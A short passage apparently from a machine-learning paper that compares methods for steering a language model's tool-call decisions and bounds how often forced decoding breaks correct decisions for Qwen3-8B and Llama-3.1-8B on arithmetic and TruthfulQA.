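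Right and wrong here follow When2Call's labels, which are the same for every model, so some of the "broken" decisions may be harmless for a particular model. The other methods can also break right decisions, although a model can't take a third action when its only options are to call or to answer directly. The reports on Probe&Prefill, ASA and tunable call rates give overall accuracy or call rates, which don't show how often this happened. For forced decoding, the published rates set a limit, because it can only break a decision when the probe is wrong. On arithmetic, it broke at most 16% of Qwen3-8B's right decisions and 24% of Llama-3.1-8B's. On TruthfulQA, the limits are 29% and 22%.
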